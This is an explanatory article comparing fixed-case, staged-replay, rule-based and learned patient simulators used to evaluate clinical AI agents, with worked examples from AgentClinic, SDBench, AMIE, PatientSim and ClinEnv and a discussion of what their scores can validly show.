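# Static and dynamic patient simulation for evaluating clinical AI agents

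## What static and dynamic patient simulators are

A patient simulator is a program that stands in for a patient and responds to questions, tests and treatments. Researchers use patient simulators to evaluate clinical agents, which are AI systems, usually built on a large language model (LLM), that question patients, order tests or choose treatments over several steps. Most of these simulators are static, meaning the case is written in advance and nothing the agent does makes the patient better or worse. In a dynamic simulator, the patient's condition changes with time and with the agent's actions. This difference matters a great deal when researchers want to know whether an agent's treatment decisions help patients, but little when the agent only has to find a diagnosis.

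*Standardized Patients in Medical Education* traces patient simulation to 1963, when the medical educator Howard Barrows introduced "programmed patients", people who learned to portray a real patient so that students could practise without risk to anyone. Medical schools now call them standardized patients because they play the case the same way for every student, so that differences in marks come from the students. For *Can we rely on simulated patients' satisfaction with their consultation*, four actresses spent a day learning to play the same 43-year-old woman, who has seen blood on toilet paper and fears the bowel cancer that killed her mother.

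The objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), which dates from the 1970s, relies on standardized patients. Candidates rotate through stations of 5 to 20 minutes while raters mark them against checklists, as *Temporal stability of objective structured clinical exams* describes. The checklists include taking a history, examining the patient, communicating and interpreting results. Few illnesses change much in a station that short, so using a fixed script is only a minor limitation.

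AI evaluation started with written questions. *AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2026) reports that LLM scores on the US medical licensing exam rose from 38.1% in September 2021 to 90.2% in November 2023, against a human pass mark of 60%. But an exam question includes every relevant fact from the start, while a doctor has to gather them. *Evaluating large language models as agents in the clinic* (Mehandru, Miao and colleagues, 2024) therefore called for "Artificial Intelligence Structured Clinical Examinations" modelled on the OSCE.

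Results since then have mostly supported them. Harvard Medical School's *Researchers design a more realistic test to evaluate AI's clinical communication skills* reports a January 2025 study in which four LLMs did well on exam-style questions but worse in conversation. Schmidgall's group turned exam questions into dialogues and saw accuracy drop, in the worst cases, to below a tenth of the original. Exam scores only weakly predicted dialogue scores. The models in that comparison are long out of date, so the size of the gap is too, but the gap arose because the agent has to ask for information in a dialogue, and that is still true. Liang (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Dynamic Clinical Decision-Making with Standardized Patient Cases*, extended the parallel with medical schools by scoring each step of an encounter, and found failures that single-turn tests miss.

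### The formal frame

Papers in this field often describe an encounter as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of someone who must act on a situation they cannot fully see. Meincke, Terwiesch and Huchzermeier (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic, Multimodal Clinical Decision-Making*, and *Reinventing Clinical Dialogue* (2025) both spell it out in clinical terms. With small differences of notation, the parts are:

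- $s_t$, the patient state at time $t$: the patient's full condition, including what no test has yet shown.
- $a_t$, the action: a question, an examination, a test, a drug, or the decision to stop and name a diagnosis.
- $T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, the transition rule: the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and the action.
- $o_t$, the observation, with probability $Z(o_t \mid s_t, a_{t-1})$: the reply, vital sign or laboratory value that comes back. It depends on the hidden state and on what the agent has just done.
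- $R$, the reward, which scores the outcome. Meincke and colleagues combine stabilizing the patient with the time and money spent on the way.

The agent never sees $s_t$, so it chooses its next action only from the history $h_t = (o_1, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$. Its policy $\pi$ is how it makes that choice.

A fixed-case simulator is the special case in which

$$s_{t+1} = s_t \quad \text{for every action } a_t.$$

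Only $h_t$ grows. The notation of *TrustMed-RL* (2026), a method for training diagnostic agents, makes this easy to see. Five of the six components of its hidden state carry a time index: the interaction history, the evidence so far, the phase of the consultation, the remaining budget and a check on the integrity of the evidence. The case information, $z_x$, has no time index, so the patient stays fixed while the rest of the consultation can change.

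Terms such as "dynamic" and "state transitions" don't always mean that the simulated patient's disease changes. In *Doctor-R1* (2025), the "state transitions" are the patient agent's successive replies. *CP-Env* (2025) calls its patient's behavior dynamic because the patient goes to the laboratory department when a specialist orders tests. Meincke and colleagues make a similar point about two well-known evaluations, of Google's diagnostic system AMIE and of Microsoft's sequential diagnosis benchmark. Both let the agent work over many rounds but implicitly assume a stable patient, instant test results and no penalty for delay.

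### One patient, four simulators

A hypothetical 58-year-old man reaches an emergency department at 08:00 with fever, a cough and three days of chest pain. He has pneumonia that is turning into sepsis, which *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes as rapidly worsening organ dysfunction caused by infection. He resembles a case in BodyInteract, the commercial training simulator that Meincke and colleagues used. If the user acts slowly, the simulated patient's heart races, his oxygen and blood pressure fall, and he stops producing urine.

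Suppose the agent gives him antibiotics at once, or six hours late, or never. What it sees next depends on the kind of simulator.

| Simulator | Antibiotics at 08:00 | Antibiotics at 14:00 | No antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed case | Findings as on arrival | Findings as on arrival | Findings as on arrival |
| Staged replay | The real patient's next recorded stage | The same recorded stage | The same recorded stage |
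| Written rules or equations | He holds steady and recovers | He worsens from a set point until the drug acts | He worsens until the run ends |
| Learned patient model | Values predicted from a history with early antibiotics | Values predicted from a history with late antibiotics | Values predicted from a history without antibiotics |

AgentClinic is a typical fixed case. One LLM plays the patient from a file of history and symptoms, another reads out examination findings and test results, and a moderator holds the correct diagnosis. The agent under test has 20 exchanges before it must commit itself. It can announce antibiotics in any of them, and the LLM playing the patient may well improvise some gratitude, but the temperature in the file stays where it was. (This is the complaint of the group behind EHRWorld, a learned patient model, that fixed cases cannot show progression.)

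A staged replay moves through a real patient's recorded stay. The next state is $s_{t+1} = r_{t+1}$, where $r$ is the record, so the state changes with time but does not depend on the agent's action $a_t$. *ClinEnv* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) divides real hospital admissions into stages and scores the agent's choices at each one against the recorded decisions. If the agent orders a laboratory test that nobody ordered at the time, it gets no result. Suppose the man's real doctors started antibiotics at 08:30. An agent that withheld them would lose credit, but at a later stage the simulated nurse, reading from the medication record, could still report that he had received them. Any recovery would reflect his real doctors' treatment rather than the agent's choices.

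In a simulator with written rules, the agent's choices affect the patient's condition. *A clinical environment simulator for dynamic AI evaluation* (Luo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulated emergency department of this kind, and *Asclepius* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Each turn lasts five simulated minutes. For a patient with pneumonia, or with sepsis but no shock, the program sets a hidden threshold at random between 90 and 120 minutes. Until then, the patient's vital signs stay near their starting values. After that, they worsen through early, moderate and severe phases unless the agent has completed every required action. Antibiotics take effect within 15 to 30 minutes, and once the agent has completed all the required actions, the patient stops deteriorating and recovers. An LLM generates the vital sign values.

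Under these rules, the man with pneumonia does equally well whether he is treated at 08:00 or 09:00, because both times fall before the threshold. The default shift lasts six hours, so if he arrives as it opens at 08:00, antibiotics given at 14:00 come just as it closes, too late for their effect to differ from that of no treatment. The shift could be lengthened, but the harm from delay in such a simulator would still be whatever its developers specified.

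A learned patient model gets its transition rule from health records instead. *EHRWorld* (Mu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains such a model on about 110,000 hospital episodes. Its state consists of the current time, the patient's demographics, the diagnoses for the stay and the history of everything done so far. An order for antibiotics returns an empty value but enters the history, which the model uses to predict the next white-cell count or blood pressure. So the three treatment plans can lead to three different courses of illness. The differences between them may not be the effect of the antibiotics, because doctors treat sicker patients sooner (the problem of confounding). The diagnoses also come from the discharge summary. If the real patient went on to develop septic shock and the summary lists it, the simulated patient has that diagnosis from the first step, however early the agent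 treats him.

Some learned models can simulate only a few treatments. Wu and colleagues trained theirs on 20,092 intensive-care stays with sepsis, in four-hour steps. Its only actions are doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, so it cannot simulate a decision to give antibiotics.

### Talk and disease

A simulated patient can be realistic in its clinical details and, separately, in how it talks, but discussions of "realistic" simulators often conflate the two. *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes constructing a clinically valid patient from giving that patient a voice. In the paper's example, one patient mentions "my morning pill for my nerves" and another reports 20 mg of fluoxetine for generalized anxiety disorder, though the clinical facts may be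 identical.

How a simulated patient talks still affects scores. Shawon and colleagues ran 500 simulated conversations with a decision aid for choosing antidepressants. The aid's top match for a medical concept was correct 47.6% of the time when the simulated patient had limited health literacy, and 81.9% when the patient was proficient. Anyone testing history-taking should want simulated patients who ramble, forget and use the wrong word. Kyung, Chung and colleagues (2025) set out to provide roughly this in *PatientSim*, using a range of personas.

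Some simulators vary the patient's attitude or emotions without changing the disease. AgentClinic's patients can distrust their doctor or arrive convinced of their own diagnosis. This lowers their confidence in the doctor, but the illness in the case file stays the same. *MedConceal* (2026) uses equations to update its patient's state each turn, but that state consists of hidden worries that the patient reveals when the clinician asks well. In such simulators, a man with pneumonia could be frightened at 08:00, reassured by 08:10 and irritable by noon without any change in his lungs.

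Nursing schools sometimes simulate a patient's behavior and vital signs separately. In *Effectiveness of Simulation with a Standardized Patient on Knowledge Acquisition*, a trained person played the patient while software displayed vital signs, which staff adjusted as the scenario went on.

The distinction breaks down in psychiatry, where mood can be the illness and conversation can be the treatment. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) tracks hopelessness and self-efficacy in simulated therapy patients as they respond to what the AI therapist writes, and *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (2026) updates its patient's state after every utterance by the clinician. It seems fair to call these simulators dynamic, but a rule for how hopelessness responds to a sentence needs evidence as much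 as a rule for how blood pressure responds to fluid.

### What a score can support

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports the conclusion drawn from a score, so a simulator can be called valid only for a particular conclusion. Medical educators have treated validity this way for some time. *Development and Implementation of an Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE)* uses Michael Kane's framework, which has four steps, each dependent on the ones before it: from the observed performance to a mark, from the mark to performance in the test setting generally, from there to real-world performance, and finally to a decision.

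AI evaluation has been less strict. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025) criticizes the field for accepting benchmarks because they look right. The paper also checked exam scores against real clinical records. According to the summary in *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), high exam scores did not predict performance on those records.

For clinical agents, three conclusions need separate evidence:

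- The agent gathers information well. It asks the man about his cough, listens to his chest and orders the X-ray.
- The agent chooses accepted treatment in time. It orders the antibiotics that guidelines recommend, early enough.
- The agent's choices improve outcomes. More patients like him survive than would have under some other policy.

Agents can do well on diagnosis but much worse on treatment. Yuan and colleagues tested agents in Luo and colleagues' simulated emergency department, where the strongest baseline agent averaged 4.39 out of 5 for diagnosis, 2.94 for completing critical actions and 3.34 for timeliness. Testing only diagnosis would have missed most of that agent's weaknesses.

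The claim about outcomes is different in kind, because it compares what happened with something that did not happen. A treatment effect is the difference in outcome between giving and not giving a treatment, for the same patients over a stated time, and the effect of delay has the same form:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,Y(\text{antibiotics at once}) - Y(\text{antibiotics six hours late})\,],$$

where $Y$ is, say, survival to 30 days and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over patients. A real patient lives through only one of the two courses. The other is a counterfactual. A simulator can run both, which is much of its appeal. But if $Y$ depends only on the patient state, a fixed case makes the difference exactly zero by construction, and so does a staged replay. Written rules return the difference their authors put in, and a learned model returns an estimate from records.

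University groups build most of the systems of all four types. Fixed cases are the most familiar type. One example is AgentClinic, which came from Johns Hopkins and Stanford and is still included in *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks. Groups that build staged replays work from hospital databases, as Lu's group at Georgia Tech and Peking University did for ClinEnv. Both academics, such as Luo's Harvard-led team, and companies that sell training software, such as the maker of BodyInteract, build simulators from written rules and equations. Learned patient models come from machine-learning groups with access to large sets of records. These include Mu's group in Shanghai and a University of Tokyo group, which trained the model in *High-Fidelity Longitudinal Patient Simulation Using Real-World Data* (2026) on more than 200 million clinical records.

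## The case for fixed cases in testing history-taking and diagnosis

Most consultations are very short compared with the illness that led to them. In *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, 2026), actors playing patients spent about nine minutes with either Google's AMIE or a primary care doctor. Diabetes, arthritis and most cancers look the same after nine minutes, and pneumonia usually does too. So a simulated patient whose condition never changes is a fair model of a real one for testing whether an agent asks good questions and reaches the right diagnosis.

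A diagnosis also has a known right answer, which the case writer takes from an exam key, a journal or a hospital record before the test begins. Scoring then only requires comparing the agent's diagnosis with that answer. There is no such answer key for a treatment, because its merit depends on what would have happened without it.

Fixed cases also make agents comparable, because every agent sees the same patients and an early mistake can't make them sicker. In a dynamic simulator, an agent that errs at the second step may face a harder case at the third, which makes diagnostic skill difficult to compare.

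In *Active Evidence-Seeking and Diagnostic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhan, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models the same 468 cases twice, once with the full record and once with only basic details and the main complaint, leaving the model to request the rest. Accuracy fell by 12.75 percentage points on average, and Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 65.2% to 49.4%. Since the cases were identical, the drop must come from having to seek the evidence. Many answers went from correct to wrong rather than to "partially correct", so the models were not becoming more cautious as information ran short.

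Fixed cases can't measure treatment effects, as critics often point out, but few of the people who use them claim otherwise. Kyung and colleagues explain that they left disease progression out of PatientSim because outcomes depend on other illnesses, lifestyle and whether patients take their medicine, and existing methods could produce "misleading or clinically unsafe conclusions". Nagda's group left out inpatient cases. Their evaluators marked treatment plans (79% for AMIE, 67% for the doctors), but those marks measure agreement with a rubric, and the plans had no effect on the simulated patients' health.

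### How AgentClinic works

Schmidgall and colleagues begin with a diagnostic question, often one written for the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4 sorts the question's contents into a structured file, which people then check. Each of the four agents receives a different part of the file. The doctor agent, the one under test, starts with only a brief objective, such as evaluating a patient with chest pain, palpitations and shortness of breath. The patient agent is given the symptoms and history but not the diagnosis, so it can't reveal the answer. The measurement agent holds the findings and test results. The moderator checks whether the doctor agent's final answer is the same disease as the correct one, and outputs only yes or no. Tests and questions count toward the same limit of 20 turns.

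Schmidgall's group tested 11 models on the exam-based cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest at 62.1%, GPT-4 scored 51.6% and Llama 2 70B-chat scored 4.5%. The others were GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Mixtral-8x7B, Llama 3 70B and four medical models built on open weights. Three human physicians averaged 54%, but their scores varied very widely. All 11 models are now old (the GPT-4 version dates from June 2023 and the GPT-4o version from May 2024), so these results don't show how well current agents would perform.

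Part of the fall from the exam scores, to below a tenth in the worst cases, may have nothing to do with asking questions, because the exam questions come with answer options, whereas the doctor agent has to name the disease unaided. The turn limit also affects accuracy. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 52% with 20 turns to 25% with 10, partly because it sometimes gave no diagnosis, and allowing 30 turns lowered it to 43%. In a sample of cases, GPT-4 uncovered 67% of the relevant facts on average, with 72% when its diagnosis was right and 63% when it was wrong. This modest difference suggests that missing facts explain only some of the errors. The comparison by Zhan and colleagues is cleaner, and their smaller drop is probably a better guide to how much having to ask questions lowers a model's accuracy.

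AgentClinic fixes the facts of each case, but the LLM that plays the patient also affects the score. With GPT-4 as the doctor, accuracy was 52% when GPT-4 also played the patient, 48% with GPT-3.5 and 46% with Mixtral. GPT-3.5 patients tended to repeat the question back, while GPT-4 patients volunteered details, such as a recent run of colds and a stomach bug. Schmidgall's group therefore recommends testing each agent against several patient models. Repeatable results also require keeping those models unchanged, which is hard with commercial models that companies retire.

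Three of the paper's authors, all physicians, rated 20 of the dialogues for realism. Their scores were middling, at 6.7 out of 10 for the patient agent and 6.3 for the measurement agent. One complained that the measurement agent had left out clotting-factor levels.

### The Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark

In AgentClinic, an agent can improve its chances of a correct diagnosis by ordering any test that fits within 20 turns. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) presents a Microsoft benchmark that puts a price on each test.

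The Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench) consists of 304 cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025 as diagnostic puzzles. The agent starts with two or three sentences about the patient. It can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a single final diagnosis. A "gatekeeper" LLM holds the complete case, including the answer, and releases a finding only when the agent asks for it. The gatekeeper doesn't interpret results, and it refuses vague requests such as "blood work", so the agent has to name a specific test, such as a blood count. A second LLM grades the diagnosis on a five-point scale. A score of four or more counts as correct because treatment would be largely the same as for the true diagnosis.

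Each round of questions counts as a doctor's visit and costs $300. The benchmark matches tests to billing codes and prices them from a large US health system's 2023 list. These charges discourage ordering everything and reveal differences in clinical judgment that accuracy alone would miss. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3 model ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests for suspected antibiotic toxicity, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. When the same model was prompted to act as a panel of five doctors, its early questions included whether the patient had swallowed any sanitizer. The patient admitted it, and the panel confirmed the diagnosis for a total of $795.

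On average, o3 alone diagnosed 78.6% of cases correctly at $7,850 per case, and one version of the panel diagnosed 79.9% correctly at about $2,400. The 21 physicians averaged 19.9% at $2,963. Their accuracy understates what doctors can do, because all 21 were generalists working without search engines, colleagues or textbooks on cases that the journal picks for their difficulty. The models' scores are also dated, since the models are from 2025 or earlier.

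A more lasting problem is that none of the 304 patients is healthy. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that this prevented them from measuring false positives. An agent that suspects a rare disease in everyone would be dangerous in a clinic, but it would do rather well on these cases.

### AMIE and the patient-actors

Fixed cases don't need an LLM to play the patient. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) used 20 trained patient-actors, half in Canada and half in India, to compare AMIE with 20 primary care doctors. For each of 159 scenarios, an actor held two text conversations of up to 20 minutes, one with AMIE and one with a doctor, in random order and without knowing which was which. Three specialists judged each pair of consultations.

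AMIE's list of possible diagnoses was more accurate than the doctors' at every length from one item to ten. The specialists rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures of quality, and the actors rated it higher on 25 of 26. But the doctors weren't used to consulting by live text chat, and only a handful of scenarios involved patients with no new disease, even though most of the work in primary care is ruling disease out.

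For judging fixed cases, the most informative part of the study is a follow-up analysis in which Tu and colleagues had AMIE diagnose from transcripts of the doctors' consultations. It did about as well as it had from its own conversations, and better than the doctors in both cases. So AMIE was roughly equal to the doctors at gathering information and better at interpreting it. The comparison works because both conversations concern the same patient in the same condition. If the patient's condition had changed in response to what each clinician did, the transcripts would have described two different illnesses.

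The August 2026 study by Nagda and colleagues moved testing to live video, with 100 scenarios, 15 actors and 10 doctors. AMIE's first-choice diagnosis was right in 91% of cases, against 77% for the doctors. The correct diagnosis was among AMIE's top three choices in 98% of cases and among the doctors' in 90%, a difference that was not statistically significant. AMIE also scored higher on history-taking (86% against 78%). Its lead was much larger on observation and examination (74% against 47%), mainly because the doctors rarely guided patients through an examination on camera.

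Two features of the video study show where this approach is running into trouble. AMIE diagnosed about as well by text as by video, and Nagda's group suggests that scores on such scenarios may be approaching their ceiling. Fixed cases will need to get harder if they are to separate the best agents. Actors can also only portray what a body can imitate, so the study left out skin diseases. A limp is easy enough, but nobody can produce a rash on request. (Another AMIE study, *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, follows its scenarios over several visits.)

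### Questions the script doesn't answer

No case file covers everything an agent might ask for. The file for the 58-year-old man with pneumonia, for example, might include a chest X-ray but no CT scan. If an agent orders a CT scan, the simulator has to respond, and its response affects the agent's score.

The simulator could say that nobody did the scan, which is true but gives the agent a clue. Nori and colleagues first had their gatekeeper answer "Not Available" and found that this revealed which requests departed from the original case. An agent that gets a result for the X-ray but none for the CT scan learns that the X-ray matters. The score then favors agents that pick up on such clues, or happen to think like the original doctors, over agents that take a different but equally sensible route. A simulated patient who answers "I don't know" creates the same problem.

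A simulator could instead treat anything missing as normal or absent. For symptoms, this is often a good guess, since most patients don't have most symptoms and case writers tend to mention the ones that matter. For tests, it can be badly wrong. A CT scan reported as normal by default would be strong evidence against the pneumonia the man actually has. An agent that ordered the scan as a reasonable confirmatory test may then abandon the correct diagnosis, while a hastier agent that stopped at the X-ray gets full credit. This approach therefore rewards jumping to conclusions, which is one of the faults the evaluation is meant to catch.

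The remaining option is to invent a result that fits the case, as Microsoft's gatekeeper now does without telling the agent. Physicians reviewed 508 of its answers, both real and invented, flagged eight as possible problems, and concluded that none had leaked the diagnosis. This is reassuring about single answers, but it doesn't establish that invented tests miss disease as often as real ones do. Because the gatekeeper has access to the diagnosis, its results may match it slightly too well, which would most help agents that order many tests. Accuracy did rise with spending in this benchmark, but that doesn't confirm the problem, because accuracy should rise anyway if tests are useful. Invented findings can also differ between runs unless the simulator stores and reuses them.

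Some systems mix these approaches. Shang, He and colleagues (2025), in *DynamiCare*, built patients from 500 intensive-care records. Their program looks for the relevant section of the record by keyword, and if that fails, an LLM infers an answer from the rest. (The "dynamic" part of DynamiCare is the team of doctor agents, which gains and loses specialists as the case unfolds. The patient is as fixed as any other.)

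Kyung and colleagues disagree with Microsoft's approach. They argue that nobody yet has a reliable way to generate missing test results, so PatientSim offers no tests and the agent must rely on the patient's history. They cite research suggesting that history alone is enough for about 80% of diagnoses. This limits PatientSim to diseases that a doctor can tell apart by talking, and it covers five: heart attack, pneumonia, urinary tract infection, intestinal obstruction and stroke. They note that even among these, conversation can't reliably distinguish a heart attack from angina.

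In PatientSim, with Llama 3.3 70B playing the patient, about 39% of the sentences that conveyed information still included some detail that wasn't in the patient's profile. Four clinicians rated the plausibility of these sentences at 3.91 out of 4 on average. But a plausible detail can still distort a score by making the diagnosis much easier, as when a simulated patient having a heart attack adds that the pain runs down their left arm.

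Inventing test results seems the least harmful choice if the simulator stores them and physicians check a sample. Labeling every invented finding would also help, because researchers could then see whether an agent's ranking changes when they exclude the cases that depended on one.

### Adding personas to real records

PatientSim also aims to make fixed patients less cooperative. Kyung's group built 170 profiles from real emergency department records, each with 24 items covering the patient's background, medical history and current visit. They combined six personalities (such as impatient, distrustful or verbose) with three levels of English and two levels of memory for medical history. This gives 36 personas, and a highly confused patient is the 37th. The same heart attack case can therefore involve a talkative patient who remembers his medical history well or a distrustful one who speaks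 little English and has forgotten what pills he takes.

Holding the disease constant and changing only the patient's manner is an advance in testing history-taking, because researchers can see how much an agent's performance drops as a result. Tu's group did something similar in simulation and found that AMIE diagnosed less well when patients had low English literacy.

The four clinicians held 108 conversations with PatientSim, usually for 10 to 15 minutes each, and rated it 3.89 out of 4 across six criteria. That is a far better result than AgentClinic's, though the two panels used different scales and questions. The raters had also read a description of each persona beforehand, so they were confirming that an impatient patient seemed impatient, which is easier than telling a simulated patient from a real one. An LLM judge gave the same patients 3.28 for realism. Most of the models Kyung's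 group tried had trouble portraying impatience and distrust, possibly because their safety training makes them too polite. Real people may also leave out details that a scripted patient would mention, and a trial at Oxford with 1,298 people is relevant to that problem.

### When the three hidden assumptions fail

The assumptions that Meincke and colleagues found behind the AMIE study and Microsoft's benchmark (no cost of delay, a stable patient, instant results) do harm in some diseases and not in others. Which it is depends on two lengths of time. Let $D$ be the time from the first question to the diagnosis, including the wait for results. Let $\tau$ be the time it takes for the disease to change a finding or close off a treatment. A fixed case is a good approximation when

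$$D \ll \tau.$$

In the AMIE studies, $D$ is 20 minutes at most, so the condition holds for nearly everything a family doctor sees. It may not hold for Microsoft's benchmark, where physicians averaged 11.8 minutes and 7.2 tests per case, because those tests could take days in a real hospital. One case is a 52-year-old man with fever and respiratory failure, whose breathing does not worsen in the benchmark however many biopsies he waits for.

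| Condition | Does delay cost nothing? | Is the patient stable? | Can results arrive at once? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 2 diabetes, first visit | Nearly true | True | Harmless to assume |
| Suspected lymphoma | True for days | Usually true for days | Usually harmless to assume |
| Stroke | False within minutes | Often false | Harmful: a scan decides the treatment |
| Sepsis | False within hours | False | Harmful: treatment can't wait for cultures |
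| Heart attack | False within minutes | False | Harmful: diagnosis may need a repeat sample |
| Low blood sugar with confusion | False within minutes | False | Nearly true with a glucose meter |

A fixed case can still test whether an agent recognizes a stroke, but it can't distinguish an agent that needs five questions from one that needs fifty, even though a delay matters because drugs that dissolve clots only help in the first few hours. A turn limit or a price per test puts some pressure on the agent, but the pressure is the same for a stroke as for a sore knee. Nori and colleagues use money as a rough stand-in for other burdens, including the time to a result. Money is a poor stand-in for time in emergencies, because a blood culture is cheap but takes a day or more, while a CT scan is expensive but takes minutes. Meincke's group gives the example of a patient bleeding between the skull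 and the brain, who needs surgery quickly and shouldn't wait 30 minutes for an ultrasound of the heart.

All three assumptions fail for sepsis, because good doctors start treating it before they are sure of the diagnosis. Suppose an agent withholds antibiotics from the man with pneumonia until a culture identifies the bacteria. On a fixed case, it would earn full marks for a precise diagnosis, even though a real patient might die before the culture results came back.

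A fixed case can mislead when the diagnosis depends on how a finding changes over time. Troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, rises and then falls after a heart attack, but in chronic kidney disease it can stay high for months. Doctors therefore often take a second sample a few hours after the first. AgentClinic's example of a heart attack lists troponin only as "elevated". An agent that asks for a repeat test would get the same result, and an unchanged level is evidence against a heart attack.

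The same thing happens when the treatment is itself the test. Imagine a confused man at home with no glucose meter to hand. Giving him sugar will show fairly soon whether low blood sugar is the cause. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 90% of people with low blood sugar improve within minutes, compared with 10% of people who are confused for other reasons. If he doesn't improve, the odds of low blood sugar change by a factor of

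$$\frac{P(\text{no improvement} \mid \text{low blood sugar})}{P(\text{no improvement} \mid \text{other cause})} = \frac{0.1}{0.9} = \frac{1}{9}.$$

A fixed case cannot simulate improvement, so the patient stays ill whatever the cause. An agent that reasons correctly from his failure to improve will then cut the odds of the right diagnosis ninefold.

Case writers can partly get around this by putting the patient's response to treatment into the history. One patient in Microsoft's benchmark arrives with a swollen, bleeding throat that antibiotics have failed to cure. The agent can reason from that, but it has to rely on a trial of treatment that someone else chose.

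## The case for replaying real hospital stays

A hospital record already contains much of what a fixed case leaves out. If doctors measured a man's troponin at 08:00 and again at 11:00, the record has both values, and an evaluation can release the second when the simulation reaches 11:00. If they gave sugar to a confused patient, the notes may show whether it helped. The argument for staged replay is that tests of care over time should use these records because nobody has to invent the physiology. A patient's infection, kidneys and drugs affected one another in a real body, so the recorded values are consistent in ways that are hard to reproduce with written rules.

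Lu and colleagues add that simulators such as AgentClinic can't go beyond the short exam vignettes they are built on, whereas a hospital stay contains a series of decisions. Hospital records are also plentiful, and ClinEnv's pipeline turns them into test cases without manual annotation. A related approach uses teaching cases, for which clinicians who have seen the disease invent the patient's successive states and write them out.

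### How ClinEnv divides a hospital stay

ClinEnv takes its cases from MIMIC-IV, a research database of de-identified records from one US academic hospital. For each admission, a program sorts the laboratory results, drug orders, vital signs and notes into a single timeline. An LLM then reads the discharge note, lists the decisions that the senior doctors made, and searches the timeline for when each one took effect. Each stage contains the events since the previous decision and ends just before the doctors acted. In the final stage, the agent is asked for the discharge diagnoses.

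If the doctors of the man with pneumonia started antibiotics at 08:30, his first stage would cover his arrival and whatever results had come back by then, and would ask for one medication. The agent under test starts each stage with no clinical data and has up to 60 turns to collect some. It can question four other agents, all of them LLMs with access to different parts of the record:

- The patient agent knows the main complaint and the medical history.
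- The nurse agent has vital signs, fluid balance and the drugs given so far.
- The laboratory agent returns results for tests that the agent requests by name.
- The history agent supplies summaries of earlier admissions, if there were any.

In ClinEnv, Lu's group tells the agent how many medications, procedures or diagnoses to submit, so that scores reflect clinical judgment rather than guesses about the format. But the agent then doesn't have to decide whether to do anything at all, which is one of the harder judgments in hospital medicine. Another is when to act, and ClinEnv removes that too by always bringing the agent to the moment when the real doctors acted. It therefore can't reward an agent for acting sooner.

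A program then pairs each submission with a recorded decision. When the agent submits the number of items requested, its F1 score for a group of $n$ decisions of the same type (normally a balance between missed and surplus answers) is simply the average match:

$$\text{F1} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} m(a_i, a_i^{*}),$$

where $a_i$ is the agent's decision, $a_i^{*}$ is the doctors' decision, and $m$ runs from 0 to 1. For a medication, $m$ is zero unless the agent chose the same kind of action (start, stop, switch or adjust). After that, it depends on how closely the two drugs are related in a standard international classification.

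Suppose the man's doctors started ceftriaxone. Cefotaxime, a close chemical relative, would score 0.8. Levofloxacin, another recognized treatment for pneumonia, would score only 0.3 because it belongs to a different class of antibiotic. Gentamicin would also score 0.3, although it penetrates the lungs poorly and would be a bad choice on its own. Partial credit therefore reflects how similarly two drugs are classified, which is only loosely related to whether the patient would do as well on either.

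### What the ClinEnv scores show

Lu and colleagues tested seven models on 3,509 admissions, divided into 9,297 stages. The strongest, GPT-5.4, reached an F1 of only 0.31. It scored 0.51 on stages where it had to name only diagnoses, but 0.17 on management stages, where it had to name medications or procedures. OpenAI has released stronger models since, so the absolute scores are out of date. But all seven models scored lower on management than on diagnosis, which fits what Yuan's group found in a simulated emergency department.

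Part of the gap probably comes from the scoring. An agent that names a related disease gets partial credit, while one that adjusts a drug instead of switching it gets nothing. Treatment also leaves more room for reasonable disagreement than diagnosis does. One of the paper's patients had necrotizing pancreatitis, an enlarging cyst and severe pain. The model and the doctors differed over whether to start intravenous fluids or the painkiller hydromorphone, and the model scored zero. Such a patient may well need both.

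Management scores also fell as stays went on. GPT-5.4 dropped from 0.21 at the first management stage to below 0.03 by the fourth, while the number of questions it asked rose from about four per stage to more than fifty. Because the agent still found a similar share of the relevant facts, Lu's group concludes that reasoning limits performance late in a stay. This is plausible, but later decisions may also be harder to predict. For one woman with chest pain and anemia, the doctors' three decisions were an endoscopy, iron tablets, and tramadol for sore ribs. Iron is an obvious treatment for her kind of anemia, but tramadol is one of many painkillers the doctors could have picked.

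Her case also shows how replay can penalize good practice. The model twice requested iron studies, a standard test for anemia with small red cells, but her doctors hadn't ordered any, and ClinEnv counts such requests as waste.

### Scripted states in teaching cases

Liang built the MedSP1000 benchmark from teaching cases instead of hospital records. It contains 1,638 cases from MedEdPORTAL, a repository of peer-reviewed materials for medical educators. The cases' original marking schemes supply 24,602 rubric items, and an LLM marks each one as done or not done. GPT-5.5 scored highest of the seven models, completing 60.4% of items, while the best medically specialized model completed 40.0%. Because educators chose the items, an agent can get credit for good care that a particular hospital didn't provide.

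Items in the marking scheme can be very specific. In a stroke case, GPT-5.5 correctly gave a clot-dissolving drug within the time limit, but lost a mark for giving 20 mg of labetalol to lower the patient's blood pressure when the scheme called for 10 mg.

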